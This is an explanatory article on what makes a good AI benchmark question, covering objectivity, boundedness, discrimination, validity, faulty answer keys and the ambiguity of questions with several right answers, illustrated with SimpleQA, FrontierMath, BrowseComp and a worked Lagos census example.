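# What makes a good benchmark question for testing AI capability

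## What a benchmark question is and what it needs

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. Researchers put the same questions to several models, mark the replies by the same rules and compare the results. Most of the models are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, adopt a definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a community of researchers has taken up as a shared way of comparing methods. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce new models, and governments also use benchmarks. For example, developers reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, when they launched GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, and the UK's AI Safety Institute included it in its testing framework.

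A benchmark consists of items. An item is one benchmark question together with its answer key and grading rule. It helps to treat these parts as a unit because a fault in any of them spoils the measurement. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, a reference from educational testing, uses "item" for the question or task alone, and AI developers often say "task" or "sample" instead.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has items about as plain as items get. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, give this example: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer key, meaning the answer or set of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, is Michio Sugeno. The grader is whatever applies the grading rule to a reply. It may be a person, a few lines of code that compare two strings, or a second language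 model. SimpleQA uses a language model, which sees the reply next to the key and gives one of three marks:

- correct, if the reply fully contains the key and contradicts no part of it;
- incorrect, if the reply contradicts the key, even with a hedge;
- not attempted, if the reply neither gives the full key nor contradicts it.

Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies, a hundred of each kind, and disagreed with the grader on two.

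The score sums up a model's marks in one number, usually the share of items it got right. But there are other ways to combine the marks, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9%. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o got 38.0%. So which model ranks higher depends on whether declining to answer counts as a failure, even though the marks are the same.

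### Objectivity, boundedness and discriminative power

Objectivity means that competent judges working independently would reach the same verdict on an answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a good task in nearly the same way, as one on which two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The judges don't need to be able to find the answer themselves, just as someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid.

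A benchmark question is bounded if it has a small, known set of acceptable answers, or if a stated rule can identify all of them. The grader can then recognise any correct answer.

Discriminative power, or discrimination, is how much more often stronger models get an item right than weaker ones. The idea comes from school testing, where it describes how well an item distinguishes high performers from low performers (*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, 2026). In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that stronger models should generally beat weaker ones on a well-designed question. They looked for items on which weaker models did better, and found some in every benchmark they examined. They compared larger and smaller models within the same family because rankings across families are less reliable. Calculating an item's discrimination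 requires results from many models.

An item can have any of these properties without the others.

The question "What is 2 + 2?" has one undisputed answer (a sensible grader also accepts "four"), but every current model gets it right, so deleting it from a benchmark would leave every ranking unchanged. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language facts behind early reading lessons, screened out such questions by trying its draft items on ten models and dropping the ones that all ten got right.

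Discrimination also depends on which models take the test, which makes it the least permanent of the properties. Leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU by the start of 2025, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives that as the reason for its 2,500 harder questions. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. An item that every model fails doesn't help rank them either. Anthropic's engineers warn that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

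"Which of these two novels is better?" has a different problem. The grader can anticipate both possible answers, but well-read judges will disagree about which is right, even with more information. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) excludes artistic tasks for this reason, since judging them rests largely on social norms and personal sentiment. A question writer could still put "the first one" in the answer key, but the scores would then measure agreement with the writer. The question might even seem to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, if the stronger models happened to share the writer's taste.

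The question "Give a prime number with more than 100 digits" has infinitely many right answers, so no key could list them all. The key can instead state a rule (a whole number, over 100 digits, prime), because a program can decide in well under a second whether a number of that size is prime. The question is therefore bounded as well as objective. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects cases like this, where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. The rule also has to cover the form of the answer. For example, 2^521 − 1 is a prime with 157 digits, but a grader that expects a string of digits would reject it. Either the question has to ask for the digits in full, or the grader has to evaluate the expression.

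Wei's example of a harder case is "Name a Dutch soccer player." The question is objective because two people with access to the records would agree on whether any given name is correct. But no complete list is readily available. A grader could check most replies against a list of famous players and look up the rest, but would mark a correct answer wrong if neither the list nor the search included it.

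The same thing happens with more elaborate tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, while working on a flight-booking problem in a benchmark called τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected solution. The grader marked the attempt as a failure because the benchmark's designers had not anticipated that outcome when they wrote the grading rule. Essays and research reports have an even wider range of acceptable answers, so they need a different kind of grading, usually a rubric, which is a list of separately scored criteria.

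### What a grader can do with a good item and a poor one

Wei and colleagues illustrate their three marks with a question asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A question asking who the best Dutch player in that match was sounds just as reasonable. The answers to the first question below are among their samples, and the answers to the second are made up for comparison.

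| Quality of answer | Who scored an open-play goal? | Who was the best Dutch player? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Wout Weghorst" | Weghorst, who scored both Dutch goals |
| Middling | "I don't know the answer to that question" | Weghorst, because strikers decide matches |
| Weak | "Virgil van Dijk" | Van Dijk, who scored twice |

To mark the goal question, the grader needs only the answer key. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for no attempt and a penalty for a wrong answer. That rule ranks the three answers in the same order whoever marks them. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too counts as "incorrect", because the hedge doesn't remove the contradiction. Plain right-or-wrong marking would give both the middling and weak answers zero. Most benchmarks have this limitation, but as Wei points out, averaging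 many right-or-wrong results gives a graded score even though no single item does.

The other question doesn't work, even though anyone can see that the strong answer is better than the weak one, because it asks for a name with no indication that reasons count. If the key is "Weghorst", the strong and middling answers get identical marks, while a careful case for one of the defenders gets the same zero as the false claim that van Dijk scored twice. If there is no key, one grader will mark the name, another will mark the argument, and a third will mostly penalize the factual error. Adding graders doesn't help here. The author has to change the question, either by asking who scored or by asking for an argued case and writing down the criteria beforehand.

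### Validity

A question can be objective, bounded and discriminating and still test the wrong ability. It also needs validity, which NCME defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. Testing specialists use the term "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure.

*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, begins with a model that has answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. That score describes the model's performance on those 500 questions. "This model reasons well" is a claim about how it would do on differently worded questions, in other formats and in real use, and another 5,000 questions of the same kind would not support it. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its questions come from a popular tutorial site,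 and the top-scoring models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The benchmark measures memory for particular solutions, even though its answer keys are correct and its scores are stable.

The prime-number item has a small version of this problem. A model that has memorized that 2^521 − 1 is prime passes without calculating, and a model that can run code passes by writing a short search program. Whether that matters depends on what the item is meant to test.

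In a real case from medical imaging, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by using cues in the wording and regularities in how the benchmark was built.

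That result shows only that a model can find the cues if it is trained to. The paper's other experiment arguably matters more, because it tested four leading models without any special training. The team gave them the questions from six well-known image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray, even if the answer key for each question is correct.

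Whether a question is valid depends on the claim someone uses its score to support, so the same question can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The Rosenblatt Award question is decent evidence of how well a model recalls obscure facts, but not of how well it reasons. Wei and colleagues are careful to leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will also be accurate in long ones.

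Objectivity and boundedness are in tension with the other properties, and an author who pursues only these two will drift towards trivia. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automatic grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability evaluators care about. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

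### One bad item and many

A flawed item is one with a wrong key, an ambiguous or unsolvable question, or a grader that rejects right answers. Any large benchmark will have some. A single one does little harm: among SimpleQA's 4,326 items it can move a score by about 0.02 of a percentage point, and it takes that from almost every model that knows the answer. (On a test of 30 items it would be more than three points, which is one reason to be wary of short tests.)

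When a benchmark has many flawed items, they distort the highest scores most. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. Suppose 30 items in a 1,000-item benchmark have keys that reject the right answer. A model that can answer half the questions correctly loses about 15 marks unfairly, which nobody would notice beside the 500 or so it deserved to lose. A model that can answer 99% correctly loses 10 marks fairly and about 30 unfairly, so faulty keys cause three quarters of its apparent mistakes. If a slightly weaker model happens to make the same error as the key on ten of those items, it gains a full percentage point, which may be the entire difference between the two.

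Some widely used benchmarks have had faulty questions or answer keys. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, describes giving up on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, after GPT-4 arrived, because when the model and the answer key disagreed, the key was more likely to be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of the errors that leading models made on older, supposedly saturated benchmarks. On one of them, the average number of errors fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after the researchers cleaned up the items. Other benchmarks in the study needed almost no cleaning, so a reader can't assume that any given test has this problem.

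Newer and harder benchmarks also have faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked leading models' answers on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks. On one benchmark with a reported score of about 32%, a leading model scored over 87% on the items the experts kept. These scores cover different sets of items, so they can't be compared directly. The researchers have not measured a corrected score for the full benchmark, but they think it could be substantially higher than the published one. All six benchmarks had faults, and the researchers suspect that such faults will be hard to eliminate as benchmarks grow.

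## Writing a question with one checkable answer

Someone writing a factual question usually has a web page open and so knows which place, year and table the question is about, but a reader who sees only the question doesn't. The steps below are meant to help the writer include those details in the question.

1. Fix what the question is about: the entity, the place, the date, the unit, the precision and, if sources differ, the source.
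2. State the form of the answer, such as a year, a surname or a whole number.
3. Choose a fact that will not change.
4. Write down the evidence for the answer key.
5. Have someone else answer from the question alone, and compare.

The rules that Wei and colleagues gave SimpleQA's question writers cover most of what it takes to write a question with one checkable answer. A writer couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct. The question had to say "which city" or "which company". Similarly, writers had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season, because a later season could change the answer. Writers couldn't simply add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the dataset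 contrived.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer test of the same kind, with similar rules. Each question asks for a single fact, and the answer has to be a name, a number or a term, because a model can guess a yes or a no. If the fact changes over time, the question needs a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" The year is enough because Bill Clinton held office for all of 1995. The same question about 1993 has two right answers, since George H. W. Bush was president until 20 January. So the question writer still has to check that only one answer fits the date.

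### Five drafts of a question about Lagos

"What is the population of Lagos?" has more than one answer, because Lagos is the name of a Nigerian city, the state around it and a town in Portugal. Published figures for the Nigerian city also differ. *The World’s Largest Cities (Are No Longer the Ones You Think)*, from the United Nations' information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), gives 12.7 million. *Nigeria*, a page on the statistics website City Population, gives a projection of 24,187,400 for the metropolitan area in 2019.

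Part of that gap comes from different boundaries and dates, and part from a dispute over Nigeria's 2006 census. The *Legal Notice on Publication of 2006 Census Final Results* (2009), in the Federal Republic of Nigeria Official Gazette, puts Lagos State's population at 9,113,605. The Lagos Bureau of Statistics' *Abstract of Local Government Statistics* (2012) gives the state government's figure for the same year as 17,552,942.

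The number matters because Nigeria uses census results to share out federal money and draw electoral districts. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007), Lagos State's governor, Bola Tinubu, called the census figures false and said a parallel count had found more than 17.5 million people. The chairman of the National Population Commission, which runs the census, replied that no other body may legally hold one. Channels Television's *Court Cancels 2006 Census Results Of 14 Councils In Lagos* (2013) reports that in 2013 a census tribunal annulled the results for 14 of the state's 20 local government areas, ordered a recount, and dismissed the petitions for five other areas for lack of proof. Nigeria has not held a census since 2006, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026).

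The table takes the question through five drafts.

| Draft | Question | Rival answers it removes | Answers still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the population of Lagos? | None | All of the above, and the Portuguese town |
| 2 | What is the population of Lagos State, Nigeria? | The Portuguese town; figures for the city and the metropolitan area | Counts and projections for any year |
| 3 | What was the population of Lagos State, Nigeria, in 2006? | Figures for other years | 9,113,605; 9,013,534; 17,552,942 |
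| 4 | What population did Nigeria's 2006 national census report for Lagos State? | The state government's 17,552,942 | 9,113,605 (final); 9,013,534 (provisional) |
| 5 | What total population did the final results of Nigeria's 2006 national census (Official Gazette, 2 February 2009) give for Lagos State? Answer with the exact whole number. | The provisional total; rounded answers such as "about 9 million" | 9,113,605 |

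Draft 3 names a place and a year, but its answer still depends on whose count one believes, and the question's author can't settle that by checking. Draft 4 avoids the problem by asking what the census reported. The tribunal's ruling doesn't affect that answer, because annulling a result doesn't change what the commission published. If the question had asked for the state's "official population", a well-informed person could object that most of the state's parts no longer have one.

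The provisional total was about 100,000 lower than the final one. The commission explains in the Federal Republic of Nigeria Official Gazette that, between the two, it corrected clerical and processing errors and took account of areas that its counters had reportedly missed. It also says that the counters recorded the people they found present, not everyone who usually lived there. An author who asked how many people "lived in" Lagos State would have to account for that difference, but draft 5 asks only for the census total.

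The evidence note for draft 5 should give the gazette's date and issue number, the table and the figure. It should also record the state government's count and the reason for rejecting it, because anyone who challenges the key will probably cite that count. They may cite a different version of it, such as the 17,553,924 given by a state official whom Akoni quoted in the newspaper *Vanguard*.

Draft 5 has one checkable answer, but it now tests recall of a line in a government document. A model that could explain the whole dispute and give a sensible estimate of how many people were in Lagos could still score zero, while one that had memorised a table could get full marks without indicating that the figure is contested. That suits a test of recall, but a test of knowledge about Nigeria's population would need different grading and a question about how to weigh the two counts.

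### What a second person's answer can reveal

A colleague working only from the question in draft 4 might well answer 9,013,534. The author would see from the mismatch that the word "final" was missing.

SimpleQA used this check on every question. A second trainer (someone the company hired to write and check data) answered each question without seeing the key and judged whether it had a single, indisputable answer that would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer had doubts on either point. They also required sources from at least two different websites. Before this stage, they used a language model to flag drafts with problems such as a missing unit, and sent those drafts back to their writers.

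They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the surviving questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues went through all of them by hand:

- 15 were right, and the grader had made a mistake;
- 7 were incomplete, such as a year where the question wanted a month and year;
- 6 contradicted the source that the trainer had cited;
- 28 pointed to a real fault in the question or the key.

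Half of the mismatches came from flaws in the questions, and the other half did not justify changing the questions. One flawed question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For another, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

The check can't catch an error that both trainers copy from the same source. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so two trainers who agreed may often have read the same article. Requiring sources from two websites helps, but websites also copy from one another.

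### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They thought the original had wrong answers in its key, too many similar questions and a skewed choice of topics. For example, 119 of its questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
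|---|---|---|
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 431 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Even out the answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those whose sources conflict | 145 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

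The team removed 3,326 questions, 145 of them for problems with whether they had one settled answer. It looked for such problems only among the last 1,218 questions, so it removed 12% of those it checked, about four times the fault rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the full set. The two rates aren't directly comparable because, when the team thinned out similar questions, it preferred to keep ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to be in that group.

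The team also changed how the grader treats numbers. SimpleQA's grader had instructions to require a match down to the last significant figure of the key. One model said that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, and the grader marked it wrong because the key was 2,111,578. In the new version, the key itself states an acceptable range:

- an exact match for counts up to 50 and for numbers that are exact by nature;
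- about 1% either way for most quantities from 51 to 10,000;
- about 5% either way for most quantities above 10,000.

This matters more than it might seem to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, went from 56.5 to 58.4 when the team added the ranges, with the same 1,073 questions before and after. (These are F1 scores, which combine the percentage of all questions that a model gets right with the percentage it gets right of those it attempts.)

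The Lagos item shows why the width of the accepted range matters. A 5% range around 9,113,605 runs from about 8.66 to 9.57 million. It accepts "9.1 million", which seems fair, and rejects the state government's figure. But it also accepts the provisional total, which wastes the work that went into draft 5, and 9,401,288, the same census's figure for Kano State. A model that confused Nigeria's two most populous states would therefore be marked correct. A 1% range excludes both the provisional total and the Kano figure. An author has to check which wrong answers lie near the correct one before choosing a range, because a general rule based on the size of the number doesn't take them into account.

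The question should also state how precise the answer must be. The Edinburgh question still asks for "the exact number" of visitors, although the new key accepts any figure within about 105,000 of it. A model that takes the wording literally and declines to answer gets no credit, even though a rough figure would have been enough.

Other changes deal with long or evasive replies. Haas and colleagues ran the old grader ten times on each reply and read the replies whose marks varied most. Under their new instructions, the grader judges only the part of a reply that answers the question. It counts a reply as not attempted if the reply lists several candidate answers without settling on one.

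*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, still uses SimpleQA Verified as one of its tests. The benchmark's scores are meaningful only for models working without web search. Haas and colleagues found that models with search get nearly everything right, as expected when every answer is on a public page.

### FrontierMath's rules for mathematical answers

Sources in mathematics rarely conflict, but much of the subject ends in a proof, and an expert has to read any proof written in ordinary prose. The research organisation Epoch AI designed its benchmark FrontierMath to avoid this. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) sets out the benchmark's original rules, which required new, unpublished problems with answers that a program could check. An answer could be an exact integer or another definite object, such as a matrix or an expression in SymPy,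 a Python library for algebra. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity.

FrontierMath's problems also had to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of getting the answer without doing the mathematics. That rules out a question like "Are there infinitely many primes?", which a model could get right half the time by guessing. "How many primes are there below one million?" is much better, because a model is very unlikely to guess 78,498. It would still fail FrontierMath's rules, since the number is in many published tables and a model may have memorised it.

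The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the current version, also state the answer type at the end, and the model submits a short Python function that returns an object of that type. A grader that runs the function doesn't have to interpret any prose. This would solve the earlier problem of a model that answers "2^521 − 1" when the grader checks for 157 digits, because the function would return the number itself.

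These rules cover only the form of an answer, so the answer key can still be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released corrections after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

Checkable answers also limit what FrontierMath can measure. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from experience of human competitions that problems with integer answers usually require different skills from problems that require proofs. It says that in the shorter competitions, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in the time allowed. The comparison is loose, because FrontierMath's problems take specialists hours or days, but a program that checks only the final object will accept a correct, well-supported guess without a proof. Epoch AI also has a companion benchmark of unsolved problems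 that programs check. Its *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the need for a checkable result there favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and excludes many important questions.

### Facts settled by record, calculation and convention

How far anyone can verify a key depends on what makes it true.

Some facts can be checked against a record. Anyone can compare the Nigerian census figure of 9,113,605 with the gazette in a minute, but this confirms only what the commission published, not that the count was accurate. According to the commission's own report, political and ethnic loyalties still distort census-taking. When two records conflict, as with Nixon's retirement date, the question writer has to find a more authoritative one, name the source in the question or drop the item.

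A calculation allows a stronger check, because people can redo it without trusting whoever did it first. Two programmers who count the primes below one million by different methods should both get 78,498. If a problem takes a specialist days, far fewer people can repeat the work, so in practice the answer key may depend on the work of one or two specialists.

Even the prime count depends on the convention that 1 is not a prime. If it were, the answer would be 78,499. Mathematicians agree on this, so no question needs to mention it, but other conventions are less stable. Tokyo used to top the United Nations' list of the world's largest cities, but UN DESA (2025), the UN's department for economic and social affairs, put Jakarta first with nearly 42 million people and Tokyo third with 33 million, mainly because the definition of a city had changed. According to LuminoCity3D's *World City Populations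 1975*, an interactive map of the data, earlier editions relied on national administrative boundaries, which differ from country to country. The new edition counts connected areas with more than 1,500 people per square kilometre and at least 50,000 people.

A benchmark question with the key "Tokyo" would therefore have gone out of date in November 2025, even if no city's population had changed. Its author could have prevented this by naming the edition of the UN list in the question. The key would then stay correct, but the question would test whether a model remembers that edition.

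## Questions that look constrained but have many right answers

The first Lagos draft was obviously vague because it gave no date, boundary or source. Other questions look precise but still have several right answers. Their writers often miss this because one answer comes to mind so quickly that they never look for another.

### Where the extra answers come from

The answer to "What is the tallest mountain on Earth?" depends on how height is measured. Everest has the highest summit above sea level, at 8,849 metres. Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller from base to summit, at roughly 10,000 metres, though more than half of it is under the Pacific. The summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is the farthest from the Earth's centre, because the planet bulges near the equator. A careful reader might even say that "highest" means above sea level and "tallest" means from base to summit, which would make Mauna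 Kea a better answer than Everest, the one most question writers would put in the key.

The answer to "How many countries are there in Africa?" depends on a convention. The United Nations has 54 African members. The African Union has 55, because it admits the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. The two organisations disagree about what counts as a country, so more careful counting won't produce a single right answer.

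A question that asks for the next number in a sequence has more right answers than it appears to. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles and with 7 if the gaps grow by one. A polynomial can produce any next number. The formula (n² − n + 2)/2 gives 1, 2 and 4 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then 7. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6 doesn't change the first three numbers, because one of the brackets is zero for each of them, but it adds c to the fourth. So c = 1 makes the next number 8, and c = 93 makes it 100.

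The number after 1, 2, 4 could be 8, if each number doubles, or 7, if the gap grows by one each time. The usual defence of such questions is that the answerer should pick the simplest rule. That excludes an arbitrary answer like 100, but doubling and growing gaps are both simple. Giving more terms doesn't always help either. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 under doubling, but with 31 if the nth term is the most regions you can cut a circle into by joining n points on its edge with straight lines.

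A description can also fit several things. The question "Which four-letter word means a body of water?" has at least seven right answers (lake, pond, pool, gulf, mere, tarn and loch), even though it specifies the length. Crossword setters can use such clues because the crossing letters rule out the other answers.

Questions that ask for the best option fail when the options are nearly equal, as in "Which is the best synonym for 'happy': glad, cheerful or joyful?" Competent speakers will differ. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) audits 1,682 multiple-choice software engineering items from the APTBench benchmark. In 727 of them (43.2%), the question did not support the keyed option as the only correct one. In one item, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A counted as correct.

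Creative tasks can have many acceptable answers even when their constraints are easy to check. For "Write a six-word story about a lighthouse", a program can count the words and any reader can confirm that the story is about a lighthouse. Thousands of stories would meet both constraints, and judges will still disagree about which ones are good.

Programming tasks often leave a requirement unstated. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had at least one requirement that the prompt did not state and that most models with passing solutions skipped. In one task, the model had to keep scrolling only when a display was "already following the end", but the prompt did not define "following". One more sentence and an example would have made the meaning clear. DeepSWE's creators wrote these prompts from scratch and reviewed them, so review by the writers is not much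 protection against such gaps.

### How often ordinary questions have several answers

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from the Natural Questions benchmark. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer and to rewrite the question once for each answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one plausible answer. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the question means the London premiere, and on 16 November if it means the cinema release.

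The team then sorted a sample of 100 items by what was unclear. Some items fell under more than one heading.

| What was unclear | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | Meredith and Derek marry informally in season 5 of *Grey's Anatomy* and legally in season 7 |
| Which properties count | 27% | Season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* has 25 episodes, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III have different career totals in American football |
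| What kind of answer | 16% | A song's singer may be the group or its lead vocalist |
| What time | 13% | "The new season" of *Family Guy* changes every year |
| Which of several questions | 3% | One search asked for both the British prime minister and the viceroy |

Many of these problems became visible only after someone read the relevant Wikipedia pages, so rereading the question would not have revealed them. People searching the web aren't trying to write test items, and a benchmark writer who follows the drafting rules should do much better.

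### What a one-answer key costs

In Min and colleagues' test set, 44% of the questions had one answer, 24% had two, 16% had three and 16% had four or more. If the answer key listed only one answer per question, a model that picked at random from the correct answers would score, on average, at most 0.44 + 0.24/2 + 0.16/3 + 0.16/4, or about 65%.

An incomplete answer key does more harm when it affects some models more than others. If a question has three equally good answers and the key lists one, a perfect model with no reason to prefer any of them will be marked correct a third of the time. A weaker model that knows only the most famous answer will be marked correct whenever the key lists that answer. If 30 questions in a 300-question benchmark were like this, and the famous answer were in the key for 24 of them, the weaker model would get 24 of the 30 right and the perfect model would get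 10 on average. Those questions alone would put the weaker model ahead by 14 questions, or almost 5 percentage points of the total score.

| | 270 sound items | 30 items with three answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 260 | 10 | 270 (90.0%) |
| Weaker model | 250 | 24 | 274 (91.3%) |

The stronger model scores ten marks higher on the valid questions but still comes second overall. Listing all three answers wouldn't help it with a grader like SimpleQA Verified's, which requires a final choice.

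Models favor some correct answers over others, and a strong model will often predict the one the question writer had in mind, so it loses few marks. But the question then tests how well the model predicts question writers, which is rarely what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Questions built backwards from an answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions for models that can search the web. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote them. A writer started from a known fact, the intended answer, and added details to the question until only that fact was supposed to fit. The writer then confirmed that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that existing models failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more details.

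Those checks are about difficulty and don't show that the answer is unique. The method makes uniqueness easy to overlook because the writer never has to start from the clues and see where else they lead. Checking the keyed answer against each clue may take a few minutes, but proving that it is the only answer means showing that every other person, film or paper in the world fails at least one clue.

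For *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese benchmark built the same way, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) had ten writers with master's degrees or doctorates combine several kinds of condition in each question. After removing the easy questions, the team had several AI systems answer the remaining 404. People then checked whether any answers that differed from the intended one also fitted the question, and rejected 115 questions, or 28%.

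One question that survived asks for a well-known television drama. Its clues are the year one actress entered show business, the home town of another actress's husband, and an actor's later appearance on a New Year gala. Someone would need to know the careers and marriages of the cast of every well-known Chinese drama to be certain that only one fits.

BrowseComp has some questions of this kind. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) matched BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of documents and removed 13 because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. One asked for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the forum credited three usernames. The true number is probably higher, because the team was looking for evidence that supported the keyed answers, not for other answers that also fit.

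Even a sound question of this type may depend on only a few of its clues. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) used a model to reduce each of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus to its two weakest clues and then look for another answer that fit both. The model found one for 699 questions. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the model counted an answer as fitting even when the documents didn't mention a clue. Still, if a writer gets one of the stronger clues slightly wrong, the weak ones are unlikely to rule out other answers.

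### Ways to find rival answers

One way to test whether a question has other right answers is to have someone argue for the best answer that isn't in the answer key. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CMASS* when they adapted questions from four older benchmarks. One AI agent looked for rival answers, another checked its evidence, and one of the researchers made the decision.

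A good rule for doubtful cases is not to use a question until a document shows which condition each plausible rival answer fails. Failing to find evidence for a rival doesn't eliminate it. One question asked what award the physicist behind the "Rabi cycle" had won. The expected answer was the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards.

Another test is to ask for every answer that fits, rather than just one. Trying this on the body-of-water question produces three or four words within seconds. The test also works on models. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly asks models for ranked lists, because a model's alternatives may be hardest to see when it gives a single answer.

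The author can also have several people answer without seeing the key, as SimpleQA did with its second trainer. Annotators agreed only 49.2% of the time on the original Natural Questions test data, which Min and colleagues attributed largely to ambiguity. *LiveAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, required its writers to give each task a unique answer, but some tasks still had several. When two people's answers differed, a third person decided whether the task was ambiguous. As with SimpleQA's mismatches, a different answer may just be a mistake, so the third person should check whether it breaks any condition stated in the question.

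Generating candidate answers with models takes less work. The question writer runs several models several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and checks each group against the question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran four models with web search eight times each on every question. People then checked every candidate and removed the question if any answer other than the intended one met all the conditions. The paper acknowledges that even this can't guarantee a unique answer.

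A clearly worded question can still draw a wide range of answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones with unlimited possible answers. "Name a tree" is easy to understand, and clarifying the wording wouldn't reduce the number of right answers.

### Why agreement among models proves little

Even if forty answers from five models all match the key, the question may have other right answers, because models often give the same answer when many would be correct. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 short prompts to 105 models, eight times each. Nearly all of the prompts were of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." There are hundreds of familiar trees, but 95% of the answers were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95% of the answers for tools, and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word accounted for at least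 80% of the answers. The one-word instruction wasn't the cause, because "oak" was just as dominant without it.

Suppose an author writes the question "Name a tree" with the key "oak" and tests it once on each of five models. If each answer is an independent draw with a 95% chance of "oak", there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that all five match the key and the check fails to show that the question has hundreds of right answers. With 32 draws, as many as LiveBrowseComp used, the chance of seeing only "oak" is still 19%, and repeated runs of one model are not fully independent.

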